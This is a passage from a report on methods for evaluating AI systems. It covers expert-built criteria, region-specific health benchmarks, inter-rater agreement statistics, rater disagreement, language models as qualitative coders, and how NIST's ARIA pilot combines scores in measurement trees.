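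Szymanski and colleagues studied one small team over one summer, so other projects may go better. The team would have made better use of the experts' nine hours by spreading them differently. Experts could spend the first three hours writing down what makes a consultation good or bad, before anyone drafts criteria or generates training data. They could spend the next three revising the criteria while watching the scores change, and the last three rating a sample of finished answers that the developers had not rated. Consent also matters, since one consultant felt uneasy about giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks".

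### Journalism: different tools for different stories

*Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism* (Dungee, 2026), an October review for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, finds that researchers have paid little attention to how news organizations should evaluate AI tools. The existing research also leaves out the business side of news. When newsrooms mostly used AI to produce content, the usual goal was complete accuracy. They now use it for more varied work, and according to the review's introduction, no single set of criteria fits all of it. A newsroom should first work out what problem it wants to solve, how staff will use the output, and how often the underlying data changes.

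A made-up example shows how much the intended use matters. A newspaper has 10,000 documents about council spending, and 40 of them reveal improper payments. Tool A flags 60 documents, including 30 of the 40. Tool B flags 400, including 39. If a reporter needs two minutes to check each document, Tool A's list takes two hours and Tool B's takes more than 13.

Half of Tool A's flags are right, compared with about a tenth of Tool B's, so a test of precision would favor Tool A. Tool A is the better choice for a story due this evening. Tool B may be better for a six-month investigation, where an extra day of checking matters little and the nine additional documents it finds could include the main story. To choose between them, an editor needs to know both how many documents each tool misses and how many hours its flags take to check.

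Tests for AI music face the same difficulty. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lerch proposes separate test profiles for different genres and uses, such as music for advertisements. A group of institutions and community members would approve new versions and retire old ones. The proposal has no results yet. Newsrooms could similarly share profiles for tasks such as transcription or document searches.

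### Development work: a good answer in the wrong country

Organizations that use AI in poorer countries have a more developed guide, an evaluation playbook that the Center for Global Development, a research institute, published in 2025 with the Agency Fund and IDinsight. It helps them find out whether a tool works as intended, engages users, and improves outcomes. Organizations also wanted to see how others had applied the advice, so the institute followed the playbook with case studies in December 2026. *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces them.

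An automated grader and human reviewers can reach different conclusions about whether a tool works. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information about sexual and reproductive health. They took 330 single-message questions on the subject from HealthBench. The chatbot answered 244 of them, and HealthBench's automated grader gave the answers consistently low scores. But two reviewers who knew the setting, one with a background in public health, then judged many of the answers accurate and appropriate.

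| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | What HealthBench's criterion required |
|---|---|---|
| Can I breastfeed in public? | No law forbids it in India; a shawl gives privacy | US legal protections and differences between countries |
| What does fitting an IUD (a contraceptive coil) cost? | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | US insurance coverage and a price in dollars |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold locally, such as rohu and katla | Fish from a US list |

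The free government hospital is probably the most useful fact in the table for a woman in Mumbai, but a test written around US insurance gives no credit for it. The reviewers also found that many of HealthBench's questions sounded like they came from health professionals, and that its criteria often required long explanations. In earlier research with the community, users had preferred brief next steps and clear warning signs.

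The mismatch is only partly due to HealthBench itself. Asking a general chatbot to mention that laws differ between countries is reasonable, because it often has no information about where a user lives. The test became unfair when it was applied to Myna Bolo, which has a narrower purpose and a known group of users.

Some of the low scores also look deserved. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues defend the answer because the drugs need a prescription and the chatbot is designed not to recommend any. But it could have told her that a doctor can prescribe effective drugs. Another user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" The chatbot took 48 to mean hours, while HealthBench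 treated it as her age. The safest reply would have been to ask which she meant.

The two reviewers also co-authored the study and worked with the charity that runs the chatbot. They describe selected examples but don't count how many low scores were unfair. The study shows that professionals in different settings can judge the same answer differently, and that the official criteria conflict with users' known preference for short answers. It didn't collect ratings from the women who use Myna Bolo, so it can't show how they would have scored these 244 answers.

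### Reporting what experts and users think

Dey and colleagues suggest keeping HealthBench as a base and adding dated checks for each region. A builder could replace the criterion "mentions US breastfeeding laws" with "states the current law where the user lives". The new criterion works in both Mumbai and Chicago, but someone has to keep the list of correct answers up to date.

Users also need a test of their own, which asks whether they understood the advice, could afford it and could get to the clinic. Safety is better left to doctors, since Samiksha's workers found medical accuracy hard to judge. Suppose both groups assess the same 200 replies from a health chatbot, with these invented results:

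| | Users could act on it | Users could not act on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors judged it safe | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Doctors judged it unsafe | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **140** | **60** | **200** |

The doctors passed 85% of the replies and the users 70%. The average of 77.5% is not a useful measure, since only 60% of the replies satisfied both groups. Developers can also use the table to decide what to work on. The 20 replies in the lower left come first because they are unsafe and people would follow them. The 50 in the upper right are medically sound but need a cheaper option, a nearer clinic or plainer words, and the users who rejected them can explain which of these changes each reply needs.

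## Analysing transcripts, interviews and disagreement

Forty interviews about a chatbot can fill a thousand pages. An evaluator has to draw a conclusion from them and show a skeptical reader how it follows from what people said.

### From talk to a finding

Suppose researchers have interviewed 40 claimants about the council's benefits chatbot. They start by reading the transcripts without labeling anything, so that they understand each remark in context. Then they attach a short label, or code, to each passage that bears on their question. These two excerpts are invented:

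> "It told me to upload my tenancy agreement. I can't do that on my phone, so I asked the girl next door. I didn't like her seeing what I get. I'd rather have rung."

> "I asked it three different ways, to see if it'd change its mind. It didn't, so I thought, right, must be true. Then the advice center said that was last year's rate."

After ten or so interviews, the researchers merge overlapping labels and write a codebook that says when each code applies.

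| Words in the transcript | Code | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't do that on my phone" | Step out of reach | The claimant understands the next step but can't take it alone |
| "I didn't like her seeing what I get" | Loss of privacy | Someone learns about the claim whom the claimant would rather not have told |
| "I asked it three different ways" | Testing the answer | The claimant tries to find out whether an answer is right |
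| "that was last year's rate" | Wrong information | Another source contradicts the chatbot |

Two people now apply the codebook separately. One codes the repeated question as "testing the answer". The other codes it as "unanswered question", because people often repeat themselves when a chatbot misses the point. They return to the transcript, see that the claimant did get an answer the first time, and add a rule to the codebook to separate the two cases. Then they recheck the interviews already coded. Ojewale and colleagues worked similarly when they sorted students' failed ChatGPT conversations into categories. For ambiguous cases they also wrote a one-sentence note pointing to the evidence, and they never needed more than two rounds of discussion to agree.

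A theme is a claim about a topic. If the topic is "testing the answer", a theme might be "claimants take a consistent answer for a correct one". Before accepting the theme, the researchers look for counter-examples, such as claimants who got the same answer every time and still checked it elsewhere. Suppose they find five, four of whom once had to repay money because of an official mistake. The researchers would then narrow the theme to claimants who have never had to do so, and report the fifth person as an exception they can't explain.

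### Two views of agreement

In codebook analysis, researchers want coders to agree, because if two trained people apply the same definitions and get different results, the finding depends on who did the coding. The method suits questions with countable answers, such as how many claimants received wrong information.

Reflexive thematic analysis, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, treats the analyst's interpretation as part of the method and doesn't aim for agreement between coders. Codes can change as the analyst's understanding deepens. One analyst might see the first excerpt as a problem with phones. Another, who has claimed benefits, might see that the chatbot made the claimant give up privacy to get help. Agreement between coders wouldn't show which reading is more useful, and people often agree most easily on the superficial one. The analyst instead explains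 how their background shaped the reading, supports it with excerpts, and addresses the passages that don't fit.

Reflexive analysis makes it harder for outsiders to tell a perceptive reading from a wishful one. It is also a poor basis for percentages, since another analyst might have divided the material differently. The council could use a codebook to count wrong answers and a reflexive analysis to understand why some claimants would rather ring.

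### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two coders agree, but they can agree often by luck if one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Values above about 0.6 are commonly considered substantial agreement.

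In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, for example, a person passed 40% of the guide-cane images and the automated judge passed 44%. If each had passed images at random at those rates, both would have passed 17.6% of them (0.40 × 0.44) and both would have rejected 33.6% (0.60 × 0.56), giving a chance agreement of 51.2%. They agreed on 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.67.

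For the board game Pallanguzhi, the person passed 18% and the judge 12%. They agreed on 78%, slightly less than for canes, but kappa is only about 0.14 because two raters who reject this often would agree on 74% by chance.

| Object | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 84% | 51% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pallanguzhi | 78% | 74% | 0.14 | 0.70 |
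| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 83% | 83% | 0 | 0.80 |

The kappa and AC1 values were calculated for this report from the study's published percentages. They are approximate because the judge's figures are averages over five runs.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and some researchers prefer it when one category is rare. In this case the judge's AC1 score is highest for racing boats, although the person rejected every boat that the judge passed. Kappa is better at revealing this problem, but it can change sharply when only a few codes change. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model's codes with people's on 60 interviews. For one theme, agreement rose from 93% to 97%, a difference of about two interviews, while kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When a category is rare, evaluators should publish the counts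 behind the statistic: how many items both coders accepted, how many both rejected, and how many each accepted alone.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, missing ratings, and scales on which 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Evaluators often treat 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the minimum for drawing conclusions.

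Alpha can also be negative. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Their ratings of the same reply always differ, but two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool differ only about half the time. Observed disagreement is twice the expected level, so alpha is close to −1. A constant gap between a lenient rater and a strict one can produce this result even if they don't rank the replies in opposite orders.

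### Careless raters and real disagreement

A low alpha doesn't show why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes, each with its own remedy. Raters who misunderstand or rush the task need better instructions and quality checks. Ambiguous rules need to be clarified. If raters hold different values, the evaluators have to decide how to account for more than one view.

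Evaluators can build checks for carelessness into the task. Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, treat a group of raters as a measuring instrument whose precision researchers should test and report. Their example is a set of word pairs that people had scored for similarity. Its builders paired "tiger" with itself, which has an obvious answer, and showed "money" and "cash" twice to see whether people gave the same score. A careless rater is likely to fail such checks, while someone with an unusual opinion should pass the obvious items and repeat their unusual answers.

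DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, provided large-scale evidence on disagreement. Most rating projects at the time used three to five people per conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming to balance age and ethnic groups, and had them all rate the same 350 conversations. They removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

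Removing people because their ratings look odd is riskier. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on DICES and on a survey of online workers. The survey's original researchers had identified which participants were careless. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed, and on the survey, no filter classified participants more accurately than assuming everyone was careful. Most careless raters gave answers similar to everyone else's, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. Fleisig and colleagues found it best to remove fewer than 5% of raters on the basis of their answers alone.

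A rater who keeps giving the same score can have a good reason. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists practice with a rubric together for 90 minutes, then score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies (92%) a 2 out of 5 on whether the AI made its limits clear. A filter for repetitive answers could easily have flagged that psychiatrist as careless.

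In an interview, the psychiatrist explained that to score high, a reply had to say outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did. A colleague was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy. When the colleague gave a 4, the psychiatrist gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Alpha for this criterion was −0.203. Averaging a 4 and a 2 produces a 3, which neither rater would have given.

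People can invent reasons after giving a rating, so evaluators should check explanations against the ratings. Here, they could check whether the few high-scoring replies contained the reminder. Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve such differences. That goes a little far for this criterion, because a rubric could have separate items for disclosing that the reply comes from an AI and for recommending professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary. The study included only three psychiatrists, so it also can't show how common each view is in the profession.

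Oesterling and colleagues fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's labels to work out, without interviewing anyone, what made that person call a reply unsafe. Some raters seemed to have misread the task, since they rated safe replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, which the instructions neither allowed nor forbade.

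Ratings also differed between groups. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat, the chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. But the analysis used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so careless ratings may have produced some of the patterns.

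Demographics explain only part of the disagreement between raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement among raters in DICES (an alpha of 0.24) but finds that their demographics did little to predict their answers. Demographics, especially age, were much better predictors in a set of comments rated for toxicity, where alpha was similarly low. Evaluators should test for a group difference before using it to explain a disagreement.

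That test needs enough people from each group. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts with three raters each and could not tell whether a two-to-one split reflected a different standard or one person's misreading. Older statistical models can make competent members of a minority look like bad raters. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that separates consistent group differences from careless answers. In simulations, its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. The model works less well when too few minority raters see an item.

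### What to report in place of a majority label

If the disagreement is real, a majority label hides it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, describes a shift toward publishing the distribution of answers. Suppose 100 claimants judge a chatbot's reply to someone whose payment is late. The reply suggests borrowing from family, then mentions the council's hardship fund. If 20 of the claimants grew up in foster care and object to the first suggestion because they have no family to borrow from, a majority label would not show their objection.

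| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up in foster care (20) | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| Everyone else (80) | 68 (85%) | 12 (15%) |
| **All (100)** | **72 (72%)** | **28 (28%)** |

A majority vote would label the reply acceptable, so the developers would have no reason to look at it again. Breaking the results down by group shows who objects, and their comments explain why. Many have no family to ask, and several stopped reading before reaching the hardship fund. The council can mention the fund first without making the reply worse for other claimants.

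The report should include the size of each group. With 20 people in the foster-care group, the true share of former foster children who accept the reply could be from about 8% to 42%, though chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. The report should also give the reasons of the 12 objectors outside the foster-care group, because a table by group can hide dissent within the majority.

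Some disagreements are harder to resolve. If one group wants the chatbot to challenge false beliefs and another finds this patronizing, the council has to choose. It should publish the decision separately from the ratings, so that readers don't mistake a policy choice for a measurement.

Evaluators should also release individual ratings where privacy allows, because the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

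### Language models as coders

Coding 40 interviews takes weeks, so many researchers now ask a language model to do some of the work. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) finds that models sometimes perform comparably to people, but inconsistently across contexts.

Tang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to code interviews with mathematics teachers. For each of four mathematical ideas, the model gave a 0 if the teacher showed no understanding, a 1 for partial understanding and a 2 for a clear explanation. Two experts had already agreed on scores for every interview. Agreement between the model and the experts (kappa) ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 with a first-draft prompt, and from 0.49 to 0.61 after the researchers clarified the rules and examples. Asking the model to reason step by step made the results worse with the first prompt but improved them with the revised one.

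Even the best setup matched the experts on all four ideas in fewer than half of the interviews. The researchers had required a kappa above 0.61 in a trial before going ahead. The revised prompt passed, but its kappa fell to 0.49 on the 60 new interviews. The trial used only five interviews, or 20 scores, which is too few to rely on.

Two AI coders can also agree and be wrong. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two copies of GPT-4o mini code material from education, law, sociology and medicine, then discuss their differences. Agreement between the copies was above 0.85 throughout, but their accuracy averaged only 0.68 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed passages and false alarms. Accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 for individual codes, and was lower with long codebooks, long excerpts, and codebooks much more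 or less technical than the text. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of correct coding than agreement between two people.

Both studies used models that are now old and far from the strongest available. Newer ones may well apply a codebook with fewer mistakes, but would not necessarily interpret better. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study in human-robot interaction, found that a model's codes tended to paraphrase what participants said. The model matched human analysts less well on abstract themes and scattered material about power across several categories. A model that coded the first claimant's remark as "disliked neighbor seeing benefit details" would be accurate, but it would miss the idea that she had given up privacy to get help.

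*Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) likewise found that models struggled to balance literal meaning with what people imply. It recommends that people do the first reading, check the model's work at each intermediate stage and write the final report. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a workshop where 25 software-engineering researchers reached a similar view. They expected models to save time but worried about bias, lost context and results that change when a company updates its model.

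A team that wants a model to apply its codebook can check it in four steps:

1. Two people code a sample of transcripts and settle their differences before they see the model's codes.
2. The team uses part of the sample to improve the instructions and keeps the rest for a single final test.
3. It reports the test results for each code, with counts, because a good average can hide a code that the model almost never gets right.
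4. It runs the model several times and sends passages with changing codes to a person. It also has people read some passages with stable codes, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare code to measure how often the model misses it. Suppose the council interviews 2,000 claimants and 5% describe a loss of privacy. A random test sample of 100 interviews would contain only about five examples. If the model missed two of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. The researchers would need to find more examples by hand, including some in interviews where the model found nothing, before reporting how many claimants described a loss of privacy.

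## Combining different kinds of evidence

By now the council could have a set of scored conversations, a list of faults from public testers, coded interviews and reviews by welfare-rights advisers. The results may conflict. For example, claimants might like a chatbot that testers got to fail within an afternoon. The council has to decide whether to report such findings side by side or combine them into a single score.

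### Sorting the evidence

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes sorting evaluations into three layers, starting with the system itself and moving outward.

| Layer | What evaluators study | Question about the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system produces | Does it give the right deadline? |
| Human interaction | What happens when people use it | Do claimants understand the deadline and meet it? |
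| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions and society | If the council closes its phone line, who stops claiming? |

A good result in one layer doesn't guarantee a good result in the next, as the randomized study of medical advice showed. Systemic impact is the hardest to study, because benefit rules and the local economy may change during the evaluation.

Evaluators can use the layers to decide where to look for harms, but not which harms to look for. Irene Solaiman and colleagues listed categories of harm in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). Seven categories apply to the technical system: stereotypes and other representational harms, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental impact, and the labor behind data and content moderation. Five apply to people and society: trust and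 autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labor and creativity, and the wider environment.

The council could draw a grid with the layers across the top and its chosen categories down the side, and write its evidence in the cells. For a benefits service, an empty privacy cell would be a serious gap in the evaluation, but an empty creativity cell probably wouldn't matter. The council would still have to decide what to do when the evidence is favourable in one cell and unfavourable in another.

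### The ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA program collects several kinds of evidence about the same product and calculates a score from them. For its pilot, five organizations submitted seven chatbots built on language models, and each organization entered one or more of three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*).

| Scenario | What the application should do | The risk it stands in for |
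|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups of users |
| Pathfinder | Give factual travel information | Confident false statements |

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) rules out tests with real personal data. Spoilers can stand in for personal data only if applications protect both in similar ways. A developer could tune a chatbot to withhold story endings without making it any better at protecting a home address, so evaluators need separate evidence before using a spoiler score as a measure of privacy protection.

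NIST tested the applications at three levels:

- **Model testing** checked whether an application had the abilities its developer claimed. The scripts were short, with three prompts about the series *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore and eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4. The food prompts included requests for a vegetarian, a celiac patient and someone with a nut allergy.
- **Red teaming** looked for ways to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to recommend driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
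- **Field testing** asked people to plan a meal or a trip, or to find out about a series, and to continue until they had what they needed.

Red teamers and field testers then filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated the information on seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Their answers about cooking and travelling describe intentions, so they can't show whether anyone got ill or missed a train.

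Seven annotators also labeled the conversations, producing 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues (NIST, 2025). They recorded a guardrail violation if an application released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. A TV guide, for example, could fail by revealing the ending or by refusing to name the cast. In 111 of the 964 risk annotations, the annotator could not determine whether a violation had occurred.

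NIST decided which questions counted toward the final score only after testing ended. The questions therefore came before a definition of the construct they were meant to measure, whereas Wallach and colleagues recommend defining the construct first. NIST says that future evaluations can decide at the design stage which questions count.

### How a measurement tree works

ARIA's score, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), is meant to measure how well an application keeps working across realistic situations and users' expectations. NIST calculates it with a measurement tree, a method that *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines mathematically. The tree divides the data into nested groups, so any two groups either don't overlap or sit one inside the other. Each group has a rule, called a summary function, that turns the results below it into a single result. The individual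 observations are the leaves, and the overall result is the root.

Greenberg and colleagues illustrate this with four observations: 1, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose the evaluators group the 1 with the 3, and the two 2s together. Averaging gives 2 for both groups and for the root. Taking the maximum gives 3 and 2 for the groups, and 3 for the root.

The grouping also affects the result. If the 1 is alone in one group and the other three observations are in the second, the group averages are 1 and 2.33, and the root is 1.67. The observations and the rule haven't changed, but the 1 now counts for half the result instead of a quarter. An evaluator may therefore set weights without mentioning them, by deciding which questions belong together.

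For the pilot's trees, NIST converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. Each tree combines the answers to each question, then the question scores for annotators and testers separately, then the annotator and tester scores at each level of testing, and finally the scores for the three levels. Most of these steps use averages, but the last takes the highest of the three levels' scores.

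### Recalculating the scores

NIST published trees for three combinations of application and scenario, scored for "validity and reliability" risk. The bottom row below is calculated from the published figures.

| | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Published overall score (maximum)** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
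| Average of the three levels | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

NIST warns that comparing the columns is not meaningful, because each column represents a different application doing a different task. So the table doesn't show that the meal planner is riskier than the travel adviser.

In all three columns, the overall score equals the largest of the three scores above it. The largest score comes from red teaming for Pathfinder, field testing for TV Spoilers and model testing for Meal Planner. Averaging the three scores would lower Meal Planner's overall score from 6.30 to 4.16, because its better results in red teaming and field testing would offset the poor one in model testing.

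Meal Planner's 6.30 averages the scores for five annotated questions, including 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality and 5.33 for guardrail violations. It comes from the scripts about hamburgers and hot dogs, and Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores are based on small samples. They suggest three explanations for the gap between this result and the field testers' milder one. The users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have trouble with automated one-off prompts, or the scripts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first would be worrying for someone with an allergy, while the third would make the overall score a poor guide to ordinary use. A developer could begin to test these explanations by having annotators and field testers judge the same conversations.

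The TV Spoilers score depends on a less visible choice, which is that the tree combines field testers' scores by taking the median rather than the average. Their answers gave 5.00 each for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for spoilers. The median, or middle value, of these five scores is 5.00, while the average is 3.33. Using the average would lower the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would then determine the overall score. The application would look less risky, and its developer would have a different problem to fix first.

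Some of the lower-level scores look too similar for three different products. Annotators' scores for superfluous information were 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Only 65 of the pilot's 1,582 annotations were about such content, so these scores are weak evidence about any one application. The higher-level averages still give them the same weight as the guardrail scores.

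### When users and annotators differ

Annotators usually saw more risk than the people who had used the applications.

| | Annotators | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder, red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 |
| TV Spoilers, red teaming | 3.75 | 3.34 |
| Meal Planner, red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 |
| Pathfinder, field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV Spoilers, field testing | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal Planner, field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 |

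The two groups answered different questions, so disagreement doesn't fully explain the gaps between their scores. For TV Spoilers, annotators gave 3.26 for guardrail violations in field testing, while the testers gave 0 for spoilers. Both could be right, because the testers judged only whether the application had revealed spoilers, while annotators could also record a violation when it withheld harmless information. An overcautious application would produce this pattern and would also explain why testers found the answers incomplete. NIST could check this by counting how many of the violations were refusals.

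The tree averages the annotators' and testers' scores, so anyone who looks only at the level above can't see the difference between them. For Meal Planner's field test, scores of 3.56 and 2.03 become 2.80. NIST plans to align the two sets of questions, which would make it easier to tell whether users had missed a problem or had not been asked about it.

The pilot was also small. The three published trees use 196 annotated sessions and the views of 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, although 457 people entered the pilot's public qualifier. NIST planned to have hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers in a full program. Greenberg and colleagues say that the trees don't yet account for measurement uncertainty and that the index still needs formal validation, so they use the index to describe applications, not to rank them.

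ARIA also leaves most of the systemic layer for later. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) write in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that the program will start with risks that are visible when people interact with an application and may later expand to effects such as workforce impacts.

### ARIA in late 2026

NIST has since turned to helping other organizations run evaluations of this kind. In March, slides from NIST (2026) listed ARIA as current work and described its purpose as giving organizations resources to evaluate their own systems. In September, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

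NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. As in a decathlon, a system goes through a set of events, and each produces data on the concepts the organization wants to measure. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6.

ARIA doesn't certify products, and NIST doesn't set pass marks for its evaluations, so an organization that uses the method has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If a company announced a CoRIx score of 2.9 without publishing its tree, customers would learn very little, because they couldn't tell which tests the company ran or how it combined the results.

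### One score or a description

Composite indices, such as the India Fairness Index, reduce several measures to a single score. This is convenient for a buyer comparing 20 models and easy for a journalist to report, but very different models can get the same score. If an index averages scores out of 100 for fairness by caste, religion and gender, a model with 90, 90 and 30 ties with one that has 70 for each, though a woman would have good reason to prefer the second.

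A composite score can also depend on things other than the model being scored. Greenberg and colleagues redraw HELM, a large collection of language-model benchmarks, as a measurement tree. The tree's upper levels use the mean win rate, how often a model beats the others on the leaderboard. If the organizers add ten weak models, every strong model's win rate goes up, even though its answers haven't changed.

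A tree can include a composite score and still let readers see what went into it. In an interview reported in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that a single number is often not enough for systems this complex. The tree lets evaluators examine specific behavior or look at an overall score. Many readers will see only the overall score, so how NIST calculates it still matters.

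Greenberg and colleagues also define a stricter way to compare two trees with the same structure and rules. One tree ranks higher only if its score is at least as high at every point. If one chatbot does better in red teaming and the other in field testing, neither ranks higher. This avoids picking a winner when results are mixed, but with dozens of scores in each tree, most pairs of real products would probably go unranked.

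Rebecca Johnson argued in 2026 for describing the values that models express instead of ranking them. This approach suits values where people don't agree which end of the scale is better. Suppose claimants ask two chatbots about a refused claim. One encourages an appeal in 80 out of 100 conversations, and the other does so in 30 and more often suggests a new claim. To rank the chatbots, evaluators would have to treat one of these tendencies as better. They could instead report both, with examples, and let the council and the claimants decide which they prefer.

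If evaluators describe each chatbot's values without ranking the options, a procurement officer still has to choose, because the council can buy only one. The advantage is that the officer is accountable for the choice and can explain it, whereas a choice built into an index may go unnoticed. Plain errors, such as wrong deadlines, don't need a neutral description.

### Weights and offsetting

The pilot's trees give annotators and testers equal weight, and NIST intends to explore weighting individual questions. GovCIO Media & Research reports that future versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerance. That makes sense, because a hospital and a film website should worry about different failures. But one product could then have several different scores, and an agency could choose weights that favor a product it has already bought.

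A small change in the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the council is comparing two chatbots on three risks, again from 0 to 10, with these invented scores:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 2 | 4.5 |
| Loss of privacy | 3 | 4.5 |
| Hard to use with a screen reader | 8 | 4.5 |
| **Average** | **4.33** | **4.5** |
| **Maximum** | **8** | **4.5** |

With equal weights, Chatbot A has a slightly lower risk. If the council gives the screen-reader problem more than about 36% of the weight and divides the rest equally, Chatbot B has the lower risk. Equal weights give that problem 33%, so the choice depends on a difference of about three percentage points, and nobody could justify the weights that precisely. The council should publish the weights before it sees the scores, then report how much they could change without changing which chatbot has the lower risk. When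 the result is this close, it should say that the weighting can't decide between the two.

The managers shouldn't set the weights alone, since they don't bear most of the risks. Blind claimants know how it affects them when a chatbot doesn't work with a screen reader, but they can't speak for people who lose money through wrong advice. Each group may reasonably give its own problem the most weight. The council could ask each group for its weights separately and check whether they lead to different choices. If every set of weights ranks the same chatbot first, the disagreement doesn't affect this decision.

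Taking the maximum prevents a good score from offsetting a bad one, but it can hide increases in the lower scores. In the pilot's results, Meal Planner's field-testing score could rise from 2.80 to 6.29 without changing the overall score of 6.30, even though ordinary use would have become much riskier. More testing can also make an application look worse, since an extra test can raise the maximum but never lower it. Random measurement error also tends to raise the maximum. If the true risk were 3 at all three levels, and the measurements had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest score would average about 3.85.

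Taking the maximum at every step of the tree would be worse. Meal Planner's score would become 9.00 because of basic functionality. Pathfinder's would be 7.41 and TV Spoilers' 7.42, both because of superfluous information, so a wordy answer would matter more than a false one. The maximum makes sense only when a high score is about equally serious on every branch, and putting all the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't ensure that.

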